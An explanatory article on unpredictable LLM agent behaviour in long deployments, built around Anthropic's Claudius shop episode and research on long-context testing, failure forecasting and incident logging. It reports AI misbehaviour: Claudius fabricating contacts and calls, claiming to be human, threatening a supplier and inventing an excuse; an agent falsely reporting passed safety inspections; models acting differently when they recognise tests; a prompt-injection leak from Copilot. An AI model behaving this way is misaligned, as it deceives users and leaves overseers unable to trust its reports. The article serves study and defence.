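# Why language models behave unpredictably in long-context deployments, and why the causes are hard to find afterwards

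## An unexplained episode and what explaining it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, using software that gives the model tools such as email and web search and keeps it working on a task for hours or weeks with little supervision. A model that behaves well in short tests can behave quite differently after days of this work. The change sometimes happens within a day, and the model's developers often cannot explain it. A well-known case comes from a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

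### The Claudius episode

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for about a month. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesalers. Much of what went wrong was ordinary mismanagement, such as selling metal cubes below cost and, for a time, telling customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

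On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no one by that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the exchange, which continued overnight, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. Lewis-Kraus gives more details in *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 *New Yorker* article. Customers had complained about unfulfilled orders, and Claudius had emailed Andon's management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of one of its workers, adding that it had also phoned the main office. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call and that there was no main office. Claudius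 made the claim about Evergreen Terrace after that correction.

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The date was 1 April, which seems to have given Claudius a way out. Its notes described a meeting at which security told it that it had been altered to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius repeated this explanation to the employees, went back to running the shop, and stopped claiming to be a person. As evidence about the cause, the explanation calls for the same caution as any model's account of itself.

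Anthropic wrote that it did not understand "what exactly triggered the identity confusion" or how Claudius recovered. It did mention that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive. For example, Claudius's instructions said that it communicated by email, when it was really using Slack. The company declined to draw large conclusions from one example, but thought it illustrated "the unpredictability of these models in long-context settings".

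Later statements have added little about the trigger. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Anderson Cooper asked Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, how Claudius could have come to think it wore a blazer and a tie. "We just genuinely don't know," Graham said. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase, published that December, mentions the "strange identity crisis" in passing and offers no cause, though it attributes the shop's bad trading to missing tools and the model's training to be helpful. The report describes no second episode of the same kind, but Anthropic had by then moved to newer models, rewritten the instructions and added tools, so the lack of a reported recurrence doesn't show which of these changes helped, or whether any did.

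In the second phase, Claudius and another agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, sometimes chatted all night and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually dealt with this through "more aggressive prompting", but it had no explanation for the behaviour.

### What a model reads and how it writes

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. The context is everything the software gives the model as input for its next output. The model uses the context, tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, to compute a probability $P(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for every token $x_{n+1}$ that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each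 computed given all the tokens before it.

Because replies are sampled, the same context can lead to different replies, and an unlikely reply will probably turn up if the model gets enough chances. If a strange kind of reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing each time, independently of what came before, the chance of seeing it at least once in a thousand replies is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, even though the model has not changed.

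In practice, each reply joins the context for the next, so the replies are not independent. Once Claudius had written that it signed a contract in person, the model was predicting what comes next in a record where the shopkeeper has a body, for as long as that message stayed in its context. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stayed fixed throughout. Any difference in Claudius's behaviour between 30 March and 1 April must therefore have come from its context, random sampling, or a change in the surrounding software.

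The system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, comes at the start of the context. Anthropic published an excerpt from Claudius's system prompt. It begins with the statement that the model is the owner of a vending machine, and it includes a name, an email address and a "home office". A few lines later comes the sentence "You are a digital agent". Claudius therefore had a written statement of what it was, among details that would suit a human shopkeeper.

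The scaffold is the software around the model that builds the context, runs the tools and keeps the notes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version, a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools based on the task and what happened in earlier rounds. The paper is about a simulated vending business that the founders of Andon Labs built before the real shop. The transcript is the saved record of messages, tool calls and results. People investigating an episode usually start from the transcript, but the model read a series of contexts instead, and the scaffold may have dropped old messages from them or added notes. An investigator would need the context from the night of 31 March to learn whether it included the sentence about being a digital agent.

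### A long deployment is not a long context

The context window is the largest context a model can accept. Anthropic explains that the shop's full history would have overwhelmed it, so Claudius had tools for recording information such as the current balance and projected cash flow. On 31 March, then, the model had only some of the history from its weeks of trading, plus any notes it had made and looked up. A mistaken note could remain after the conversation that produced it had ended.

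How much of the history Claudius had in context is less certain. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund recalled that the first version of the shop used almost exactly the same code as Vending-Bench, with the simulated parts swapped out. In most Vending-Bench experiments, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of history at each step and could store information in a scratchpad and two kinds of database. If the shop kept that limit, Claudius never had more than 30,000 tokens of history in context, about the length of a novella, however many weeks the shop stayed open.

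Vending-Bench runs consumed around 25 million tokens each, but most of that must be repetition, because the scaffold sends the recent history again at every step. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. If half of those are the model's own, a run involves up to 1,000 calls of up to 30,000 tokens each, or at most 30 million tokens in total. Nearly all of that is text the model had already processed at the previous step.

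Backlund and Petersson also checked whether their agents broke down when this 30,000-token memory filled up. For nine models they compared the average number of simulated days before the agent stopped selling anything with the average number before the memory was full. The correlation was 0.167, which is close to nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory had filled, on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 24 days before. Nine averages, each over five runs, are a thin basis for a correlation. Nor does the result make length irrelevant: when the two varied the memory of one model, GPT-4o mini, the versions with more memory did worse. Still, it counts against the simple story in which the context grows until the model fails. (Backlund's recollection in the Latent Space interview was closer to the simple story, namely that very full context windows crashed the models. The paper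 supports something weaker.)

Anthropic's phrase "long-context settings" therefore covers two conditions that can occur separately, a long deployment and a long context. An agent can work for a month on short contexts and go wrong because it has had thousands of chances to, or because a false note keeps reappearing. A single request that includes several books can fill a large context window in a minute.

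### Four questions in one "why"

One way to explain why Claudius claimed to be human is to find the trigger, meaning the part of the context without which the behaviour would have been much less likely. Anthropic said it could not identify the trigger. The answer also depends on which behaviour is being explained. Claudius's claim to have visited Evergreen Terrace implies that it is human, but its claim to have exchanged messages with the invented Sarah does not, since a digital agent could have done that. The two claims may have had different triggers, and the end of the episode also needs explaining. Candidates include the quarrel itself and the human-sounding details in the system prompt, but the published account does not show which was responsible.

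A person deciding whether to use the same model elsewhere would care more about its disposition, or what it tends to do across many contexts. Vending-Bench separates disposition from trigger fairly cleanly because the trigger is known. Backlund and Petersson found that the agents usually failed in the same way. An email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It tried to restock the machine and got an error because the delivery didn't arrive until later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

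The models then failed in different ways. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the $2 daily fee continued, wrote to the FBI about "automated cyber financial crime". In another, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. An investigator who had found the misread delivery date would know what triggered all three failures, but could not have predicted from it that Claude would write to the FBI.

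Claudius's underlying disposition is also unclear. The model may tend to claim to be human when someone challenges it about a human act, or it may tend more generally to defend whatever it has already written, which in this case included a claim to have visited in person. The episode fits both descriptions, but they lead to different expectations about the next deployment.

The question can also be about the computation inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers can sometimes find a pattern in them that goes with a trait. One such pattern is the Assistant Axis, which Anthropic defines as the mean difference in activations between the Assistant, the character a chatbot normally presents to users, and other characters the model can play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that pushing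 a model's activations away from the Assistant end of this axis appears to make it "forget" that it is an AI. Suppose someone had recorded Claudius's activations on the morning of 1 April and found them far from that end. This would be a real discovery about the model's state when it wrote about the blazer, but it would not show what in the context had moved the activations there. Finding the message that triggered the episode would likewise not show what that message did inside the model.

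The last question is what in training created the disposition. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do answer this one, and the blazer is one of their examples. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict an enormous range of documents, which requires learning to simulate the people who appear in them. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Because so many of the characters are human, the model sometimes produces an Assistant who is literally human. Claudius looks less unusual beside the milder cases that Marks and colleagues give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes of "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, and OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

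But the training was over before the shop opened. The same weights were running on 30 March, before any of the claims that Anthropic reports, and on 2 April, after the claims had stopped, so training alone cannot explain why the behaviour began on a Monday afternoon and ended the next day. Marks and colleagues also use the episode as evidence for their theory, so to avoid circularity, confidence in the theory as an explanation of the episode has to rest on the other evidence. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the argument, Anthropic says it is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete.

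Graham's "we just genuinely don't know" is compatible with the persona explanation that came out a few months later. Marks and colleagues explain why a Claude model would be able to play a human shopkeeper at all, but what triggered that character on 31 March is still unknown.

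## Testing a model for long use before it is deployed

Andon Labs had a simulated shop, Vending-Bench, before it had a real one, but the quarrel of 31 March could hardly have happened in the simulation. A program calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week, so no customer ever writes to the agent or objects that it cannot wear a blazer. Suppliers do answer emails, but Backlund and Petersson explain that another language model writes the replies.

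Many tests are even less like a real deployment. They give the model one request in an otherwise empty context, score the reply and start afresh. They leave out the length of a deployment and most of what fills its context, such as old tool results, messages from users who come and go, and the model's own earlier outputs. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated workplace scenarios, includes an example of how earlier outputs can affect later actions. An agent that handled building permits looked up the inspection records, which showed that a fire-safety check was still pending. When the user pressed it to hurry, it wrote a summary saying that the records showed no problem. One turn later it closed the permit on the grounds that every inspection had passed. A test that ended after one turn would have recorded only the first step, which was correct.

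Someone designing a longer test has to choose what fills the context, where the task appears in it, how many turns to allow and how many times to repeat the whole run. Each choice can change the result.

### Padding the context

The easiest way to lengthen a test is to add text that the task does not need. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a user asks an agent with simulated tools to do something harmful, such as commit fraud or spread disinformation. They also ran benign tasks to measure ability alone. To limit the effect of task difficulty, they used the easiest version of each of the 44 tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

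The padding ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and was of four kinds: random tokens, fiction, articles and textbooks related to the task's subject, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. It went either before the task, like history from earlier work, or after it, as if the user had pasted in more material.

Adding random tokens after a harmful task changed two models' refusal rates in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without this padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and fewer as the padding grew. Its final rate was about 10% according to the abstract, but half the starting rate, or about 40%, according to the results section. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, so only the direction of the change is safe to rely on. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's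 refusal rate was fairly steady until the input neared the limit of its context window, then jumped.

Both shifts reflect more than a change in how safe the model is. Grok 4 Fast's score on the benign tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, with most of the fall between 50,000 and 100,000. A model that can no longer finish anything may refuse less often without doing more harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score on benign tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. A refusal rate at a given length means little without the score on benign tasks at the same length.

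The kind of padding and its position mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, then with related articles, then with random tokens, and worst with the other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order. Both models lost ability faster when the padding came after the task, possibly because the instructions then lay far from the point where the model was writing. A tester who had put fiction before the task would probably have reported a much milder problem. (The four models did not include any from the Claude family, and filters run by the companies that served the models may account for some of the refusals.)

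Averages can also hide most of what padding does. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless letter strings in front of questions from four benchmarks. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the padding and 20 with it. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. The average change over $N$ questions and the instability are

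$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i, \qquad \mathcal{I}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

If half the questions become ten points easier and half become ten points harder, the average change is zero and the instability is ten points.

With padding added, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, but it lost 26.2 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. Mistral Large 3 lost an average of 3.0 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 53.2 on the worst-hit tenth. Some questions will look bad by chance, so picking out the worst tenth exaggerates the damage. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues estimated how large the effect would be with no padding and subtracted it.

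The affected questions were also hard to predict. Across pairs of models, the correlation between the changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00. Even within one model, GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 and 10,000 tokens of padding was 0.08. A list of fragile questions for one model at one length would therefore be little use for another model or length. Allowing GPT-5.4 to reason before answering, even briefly, made it much more stable but did not remove the effect. These tests used single questions with known answers, whereas an agent may take thousands of steps, any of which could involve a question from the affected tenth.

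### Lengthening the conversation

Padding the context does not test how a model handles a user who responds to it and keeps pushing. To test this, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who wants something harmful and never gives up, while another copy answered as the assistant (*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*). They used three models whose weights anyone can download and two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. They measured depth by counting messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 101 is the assistant's 51st reply.

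For short conversations they followed every branch of a tree. The assistant wrote two alternative replies, the user wrote two follow-ups to each, and so on down to depth 11, which gives $2^{11}=2{,}048$ complete conversations. A tree of depth 101 would be far too large, so there they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The share of safe replies fell in every case:

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
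|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, the share fell further over the first six replies than over the next 45. A test of six replies would have found the problem but understated its size.

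Salmani and Lewis say they have not shown that accumulated context is the only cause of the models' decline. The number of turns, the user's messages and the assistant's own concessions accumulate together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The classifier rated the user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, which counts against the idea that the user simply became more aggressive. But a message can look harmless and still serve a harmful aim, and the classifier may rate a reply differently after a long hostile exchange. The experiment also used only two requests, which is too few to show how common the decline is.

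Jia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison over a shorter range. They ran the same 180 scenarios twice, with the same models, attacker settings and judge, allowing at most four turns the first time and at most ten the second. The judge found 78 runs (43.3%) unsafe with the four-turn limit and 89 (49.4%) with the ten-turn limit. Their significance test, which uses only the scenarios whose outcome changed, gives a p-value of 0.035. This implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and six went from unsafe to safe. Those six changes are probably due more to random sampling than to any benefit of extra turns.

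Unsafe runs rose from 22 to 28 out of 35 in the category for small errors that build up over many steps, but stayed at 22 out of 35 in the category for goals that shift under pressure. Short tests also caught many of the failures. Jia and colleagues traced 170 unsafe runs to the first unsafe decision, and in 93 of them it came within the first two turns. A longer test is most useful for failures that need time to develop, and ten turns may still be too few for some of those.

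### Sessions that never reset

Deployed agents often go from one job to the next with the same history and files. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) recreated this with two existing benchmarks. One simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and contacts, and the other, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of real issues from software projects. An agent worked through up to 20 smartphone tasks or up to 40 software issues in a single session. They also ran each task in a fresh session for comparison.

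On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well either way, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points. The averages understate the loss of consistency. GPT-5.4's average success on SWE-Bench Pro changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. That share fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set.

The agents also wrote 20–60% fewer tokens per task. On the smartphone tasks, this began with the second task, long before the context was full. They saved effort partly by reusing their own scripts, including the mistakes in them. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused that limit in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Runs whose scripts had fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked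 that they had everything. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks may account for part of the gap.

All three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro when Froger and colleagues raised the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens, which let the agents keep nearly all of their raw history. A window of 32,000 tokens also caused trouble, because the scaffold had to keep replacing the history with summaries.

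Some behaviour appeared only in the long sessions. In a pilot run that the team later excluded, a configuration mistake left the official solutions in the hidden history of the software project. The agents found them during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered. Improvements can also be hard to see in a short test. After the team trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, in long sessions, its score rose from 25.6% to 42.0% on SWE-Bench Pro tasks run in sequence, but only from 45.8% to 48.0% on the same tasks run separately.

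Vending-Bench goes further, since each run is one continuous job. Its published results come from models that are now old, but they show how much identical long runs can differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each of five runs with $500 and ended with $2,217.93 on average. In its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run, while the other four failed within a few days without a sale. Backlund and Petersson had only one human run for comparison, so we can only guess how much people's results would vary.

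The agent's breakdowns had little to do with when its memory filled up, so a test that covers only behavior near that limit would miss many of them. Performance declined even in runs where the memory held only 10,000 tokens.

Stopping a test at the first failure also loses information about whether and how the model recovers. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead at message 245 of one run and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. Around message 1,081, it used the date on an old delivery email to establish that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock, and resumed selling. Claudius also recovered. Andon Labs has since made its simulation longer. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending simulation, reports that Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and that a further version has several agents compete.

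### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate $p$ may still be above zero. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate that the result leaves open is the one at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05, \qquad p\approx 0.003.$$

That is 0.3%, or about three divided by the number of tests.

Now suppose the true rate is a tenth of this, 0.03% per step. A test of 1,000 steps would come back clean about 74% of the time. An agent that takes 10,000 steps would still fail at least once with probability

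$$1-(1-0.0003)^{10000}\approx 0.95.$$

The test would probably miss a failure that would almost certainly occur in deployment. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.03% with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 tests without a failure.

Both calculations assume the steps are independent, but when steps share a context, one bad step can make others more likely. Suppose one run in a hundred falls into a loop and produces 300 bad steps out of 10,000, while the other 99 runs have none. The average rate is again 0.03% per step, but the chance that a given run contains a failure is 1% rather than 95%. In one Vending-Bench run, o3-mini fell into a loop of this sort and typed out its tool calls for about 1,300 messages, and it would be misleading to count that as hundreds of separate failures.

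Dependence between steps can also make the risk higher than the formula suggests. If the risk rises as false notes and earlier mistakes accumulate, completing the first thousand steps without a failure is little evidence about the risk at step 8,000.

It is therefore safer to count whole runs, but testing enough of them takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's first month with the real shop was only one run. Even five runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% per run, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such runs. At Vending-Bench's 25 million tokens per run, 300 runs would use 7.5 billion tokens to test one model in one version of one simulated business.

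### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers can reduce the cost by measuring how close each test came to failing. Tests are usually recorded as pass or fail, but the model has some probability of failing on each input, which testers can estimate by sampling many replies to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74.0% of them. Figures like the second depend on a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of the requests, even if every reply were harmless.

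Sampling this much is slow, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by shifting its activations towards harmful replies. They then correct for the change. For an input $c$, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is

$$\hat{Q}(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where the $k$ replies $x_i$ come from the unsafe version $q$, $p$ is the original model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's activations, and the answer holds for one exact input. Harmless rewording of a request sometimes changed the risk by several orders of magnitude.

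To get from tested inputs to untested ones, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look at the riskiest inputs in a small sample. The probability that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. The highest one in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, and they found that it often rises in a regular way. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one input in $n$ exceeds, then

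$$-\log\bigl(-\log Q(n)\bigr)\approx \alpha+\beta\log n.$$

The method fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the ten riskiest inputs in the test and extends the line.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs, $n$, divides the exponent of the riskiest input's failure probability by a constant. If the riskiest input in a hundred has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in a thousand has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast for ten thousand inputs is then about $10^{-2.67}$, or one in 460, and for a hundred thousand it is about one in 60. Testers would have seen no failures in the first thousand inputs, but they could still forecast the risk for larger numbers.

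Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 inputs to predict the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The researchers also varied the system prompt and forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. This test is closer to an ordinary deployment, but they note that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does elsewhere.

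*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the system to be more predictable instead of improving the forecast. After training, the system's performance on a few tasks can be used to forecast its worst performance on many accurately.

The main weakness of these methods for long use is that they treat inputs as separate draws from one fixed source, but by step 5,000 an agent's input is a context it has largely written itself. A tester could save contexts from many long runs and estimate the risk of the next step in each, but someone would still have to produce those runs. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when deployment inputs differ in kind from test inputs.

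### Realistic tests and tests that a model recognises

A model's output depends on everything in its context, including signs that the situation is a test. A model that has learned to behave carefully when its context looks like a test may pass and then behave differently in deployment. Long tests are especially prone to this problem because the invented scenario has to stay believable for hundreds of messages.

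Random tokens and lists of tasks to ignore are obvious signs of a test, but subtler signs are easy to leave in by accident. In one scenario from Jia and colleagues, an agent sorts hospital patients by urgency and must not make the final decision without a clinician. The tool that lets it do so is called "generated_risky_decision_tool", a name that a hospital's software would not use. GPT-4o-mini still used the tool on its first turn, but another model might treat the name as a warning and pass for that reason.

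Using real sessions avoids much of this. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from a model's previous usage or running a small trial with real users first. For a long deployment, a developer could take saved sessions, cut each one off partway through, and have the new model continue. Froger and colleagues did something similar for training. They had an early version of their model work until its history exceeded about 100,000 tokens, froze the history and files, and had the model continue with six more tasks. Only about a quarter of the tasks in the frozen histories had succeeded, so the model started with realistic failures and imperfect summaries.

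One drawback of a saved session is that its history contains the old model's outputs, including mistakes the new model might never have made. The new model might also have made different mistakes and built on them. The users' messages respond to the old model, so they soon stop matching the conversation once the new model takes over. Past usage also covers only the jobs that people have already given to a model, so a company about to let a model run a shop for the first time has no earlier sessions of that kind to sample from.

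## Keeping a record that an investigation can use

A company with no earlier sessions to test on can still make sure its first deployment leaves a usable record. The public record of the Claudius episode is a few quoted messages and a description of some notes. These show that Claudius invented Sarah before it claimed to have visited Evergreen Terrace, but not what the model's context contained at either moment.

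### What to save for each model call

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as a badly written system prompt), contextual factors (such as a broken tool or a malicious email) and what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking an input. They then give a long list of the information an investigator would need to test for each. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post that argues for careful investigation of why a model took a harmful action, proposes a shorter minimum list: the message history and snapshots of the file system.

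For an agent that works for weeks, a useful record of each call would include the following:

| What to save | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| The exact context sent | Did the model still have the sentence "You are a digital agent"? |
| Model version | Did the same model produce every reply? |
| Sampling settings, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is | How much could the reply have varied by chance? |
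| Written reasoning | What did the model write before it acted? |
| Tool calls, results and errors | Did the agent send the email, or only write that it had? |
| Notes and summaries, with every earlier version | When did a false statement enter the notes, and which later calls included it? |
| Files and tool state, before and after | What could the agent have looked up, and what did it change? |
| Changes to prompts, tools and scaffold | Did anything else change just before the behaviour did? |

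The transcript can't replace the first item, because it may differ from what the model read. Saving every context takes little storage. At about four characters per token, the 25 million tokens of a Vending-Bench run come to roughly 100 MB. A scaffold could use even less space by storing each message once and listing which messages went into each call.

Tool state is easy to leave out of a record. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent that leaves a log of browser snapshots. The log may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, although that choice still affects what happens. They suggest recording details such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent's work.

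A list of changes can sometimes settle a case quickly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a modification of the system prompt. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had found it harder to isolate a cause when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and could say only that they may have caused the problem together. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system includes recent changes in the evidence for each failure, but does not assume that a change caused a failure just because the two coincided. When it cannot isolate a cause, it keeps the label "unknown".

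Outsiders often have much less than this. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To tell which happened, an investigator would want the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, though how far to trust that reasoning is a separate problem.

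Even a complete record may not allow an exact rerun. According to the post on warning shots, an agent may have used live external services, which a snapshot of its files does not preserve. Claudius also dealt with live people, whose behavior a rerun may not reproduce.

### Storing activations or computing them again

None of the items in the table records what happened inside the model. One could save the activations too, but they are far larger than the text. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token, and the length of that list is the model's width. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number, one list per layer takes

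$$80\times 8{,}192\times 2=1{,}310{,}720\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 1.3 MB per token. A context of 200,000 tokens needs about 262 GB, while its text takes up less than 1 MB.

Storing activations is harder for a long deployment. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so they change whenever the scaffold drops an old message from the start of the history. Storing each message's activations once would not be enough, and saving them afresh for all 25 million tokens of a Vending-Bench run would take about 33 TB.

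Saving only one layer cuts the 262 GB to 3.3 GB, and saving only the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, cuts it to almost nothing. But someone has to decide before the incident which layer or property will matter, and it's very unlikely that anyone at Anthropic would have set up a probe for wearing a blazer.

The alternative is to save the text and recompute the activations when someone needs them. The saved text already includes the model's outputs, so the investigator doesn't need to sample again. Running the same tokens through the model reproduces the original activations, apart from small numerical differences. This requires the exact tokens, including any reasoning that was in the context, and the same weights, which the provider may have deleted. For Claudius, only Anthropic could do this, and only if it kept both the contexts and that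 version of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A different model can stand in for the one that acted. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, ran small open models over saved logs and used the models' activations to look for the step where each run had gone wrong. This works with logs from closed models, but it shows how the stand-in processes the text, which may differ from how the original model did.

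### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A good log shows what happened, in what order, and what the model had been given at each point, but not which of these affected the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that one trace may support several causal explanations.

The best-known attempt to measure this difficulty is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on a question. The task is to name the agent responsible and the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with a mistaken action at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The decisive error is at the earliest step whose correction would have saved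 the run:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t: Z(\tau)=1,\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

Three experts judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. They spent 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to language models, mainly GPT-4o. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, with 14.2% accuracy. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

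Later methods do much better. On the 126 shorter logs, which have at most ten steps, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the right agent in 71.2% of logs and the right step in 55.2%, using Claude Opus 5. Random guessing finds the right step in 19%. On the 58 longer logs, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports finding the right agent in 74.1% and the right step in 32.8%, or 19 logs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found the right step in 34.5%, but they tested on only 29 of these 58 logs, so that is about ten logs.

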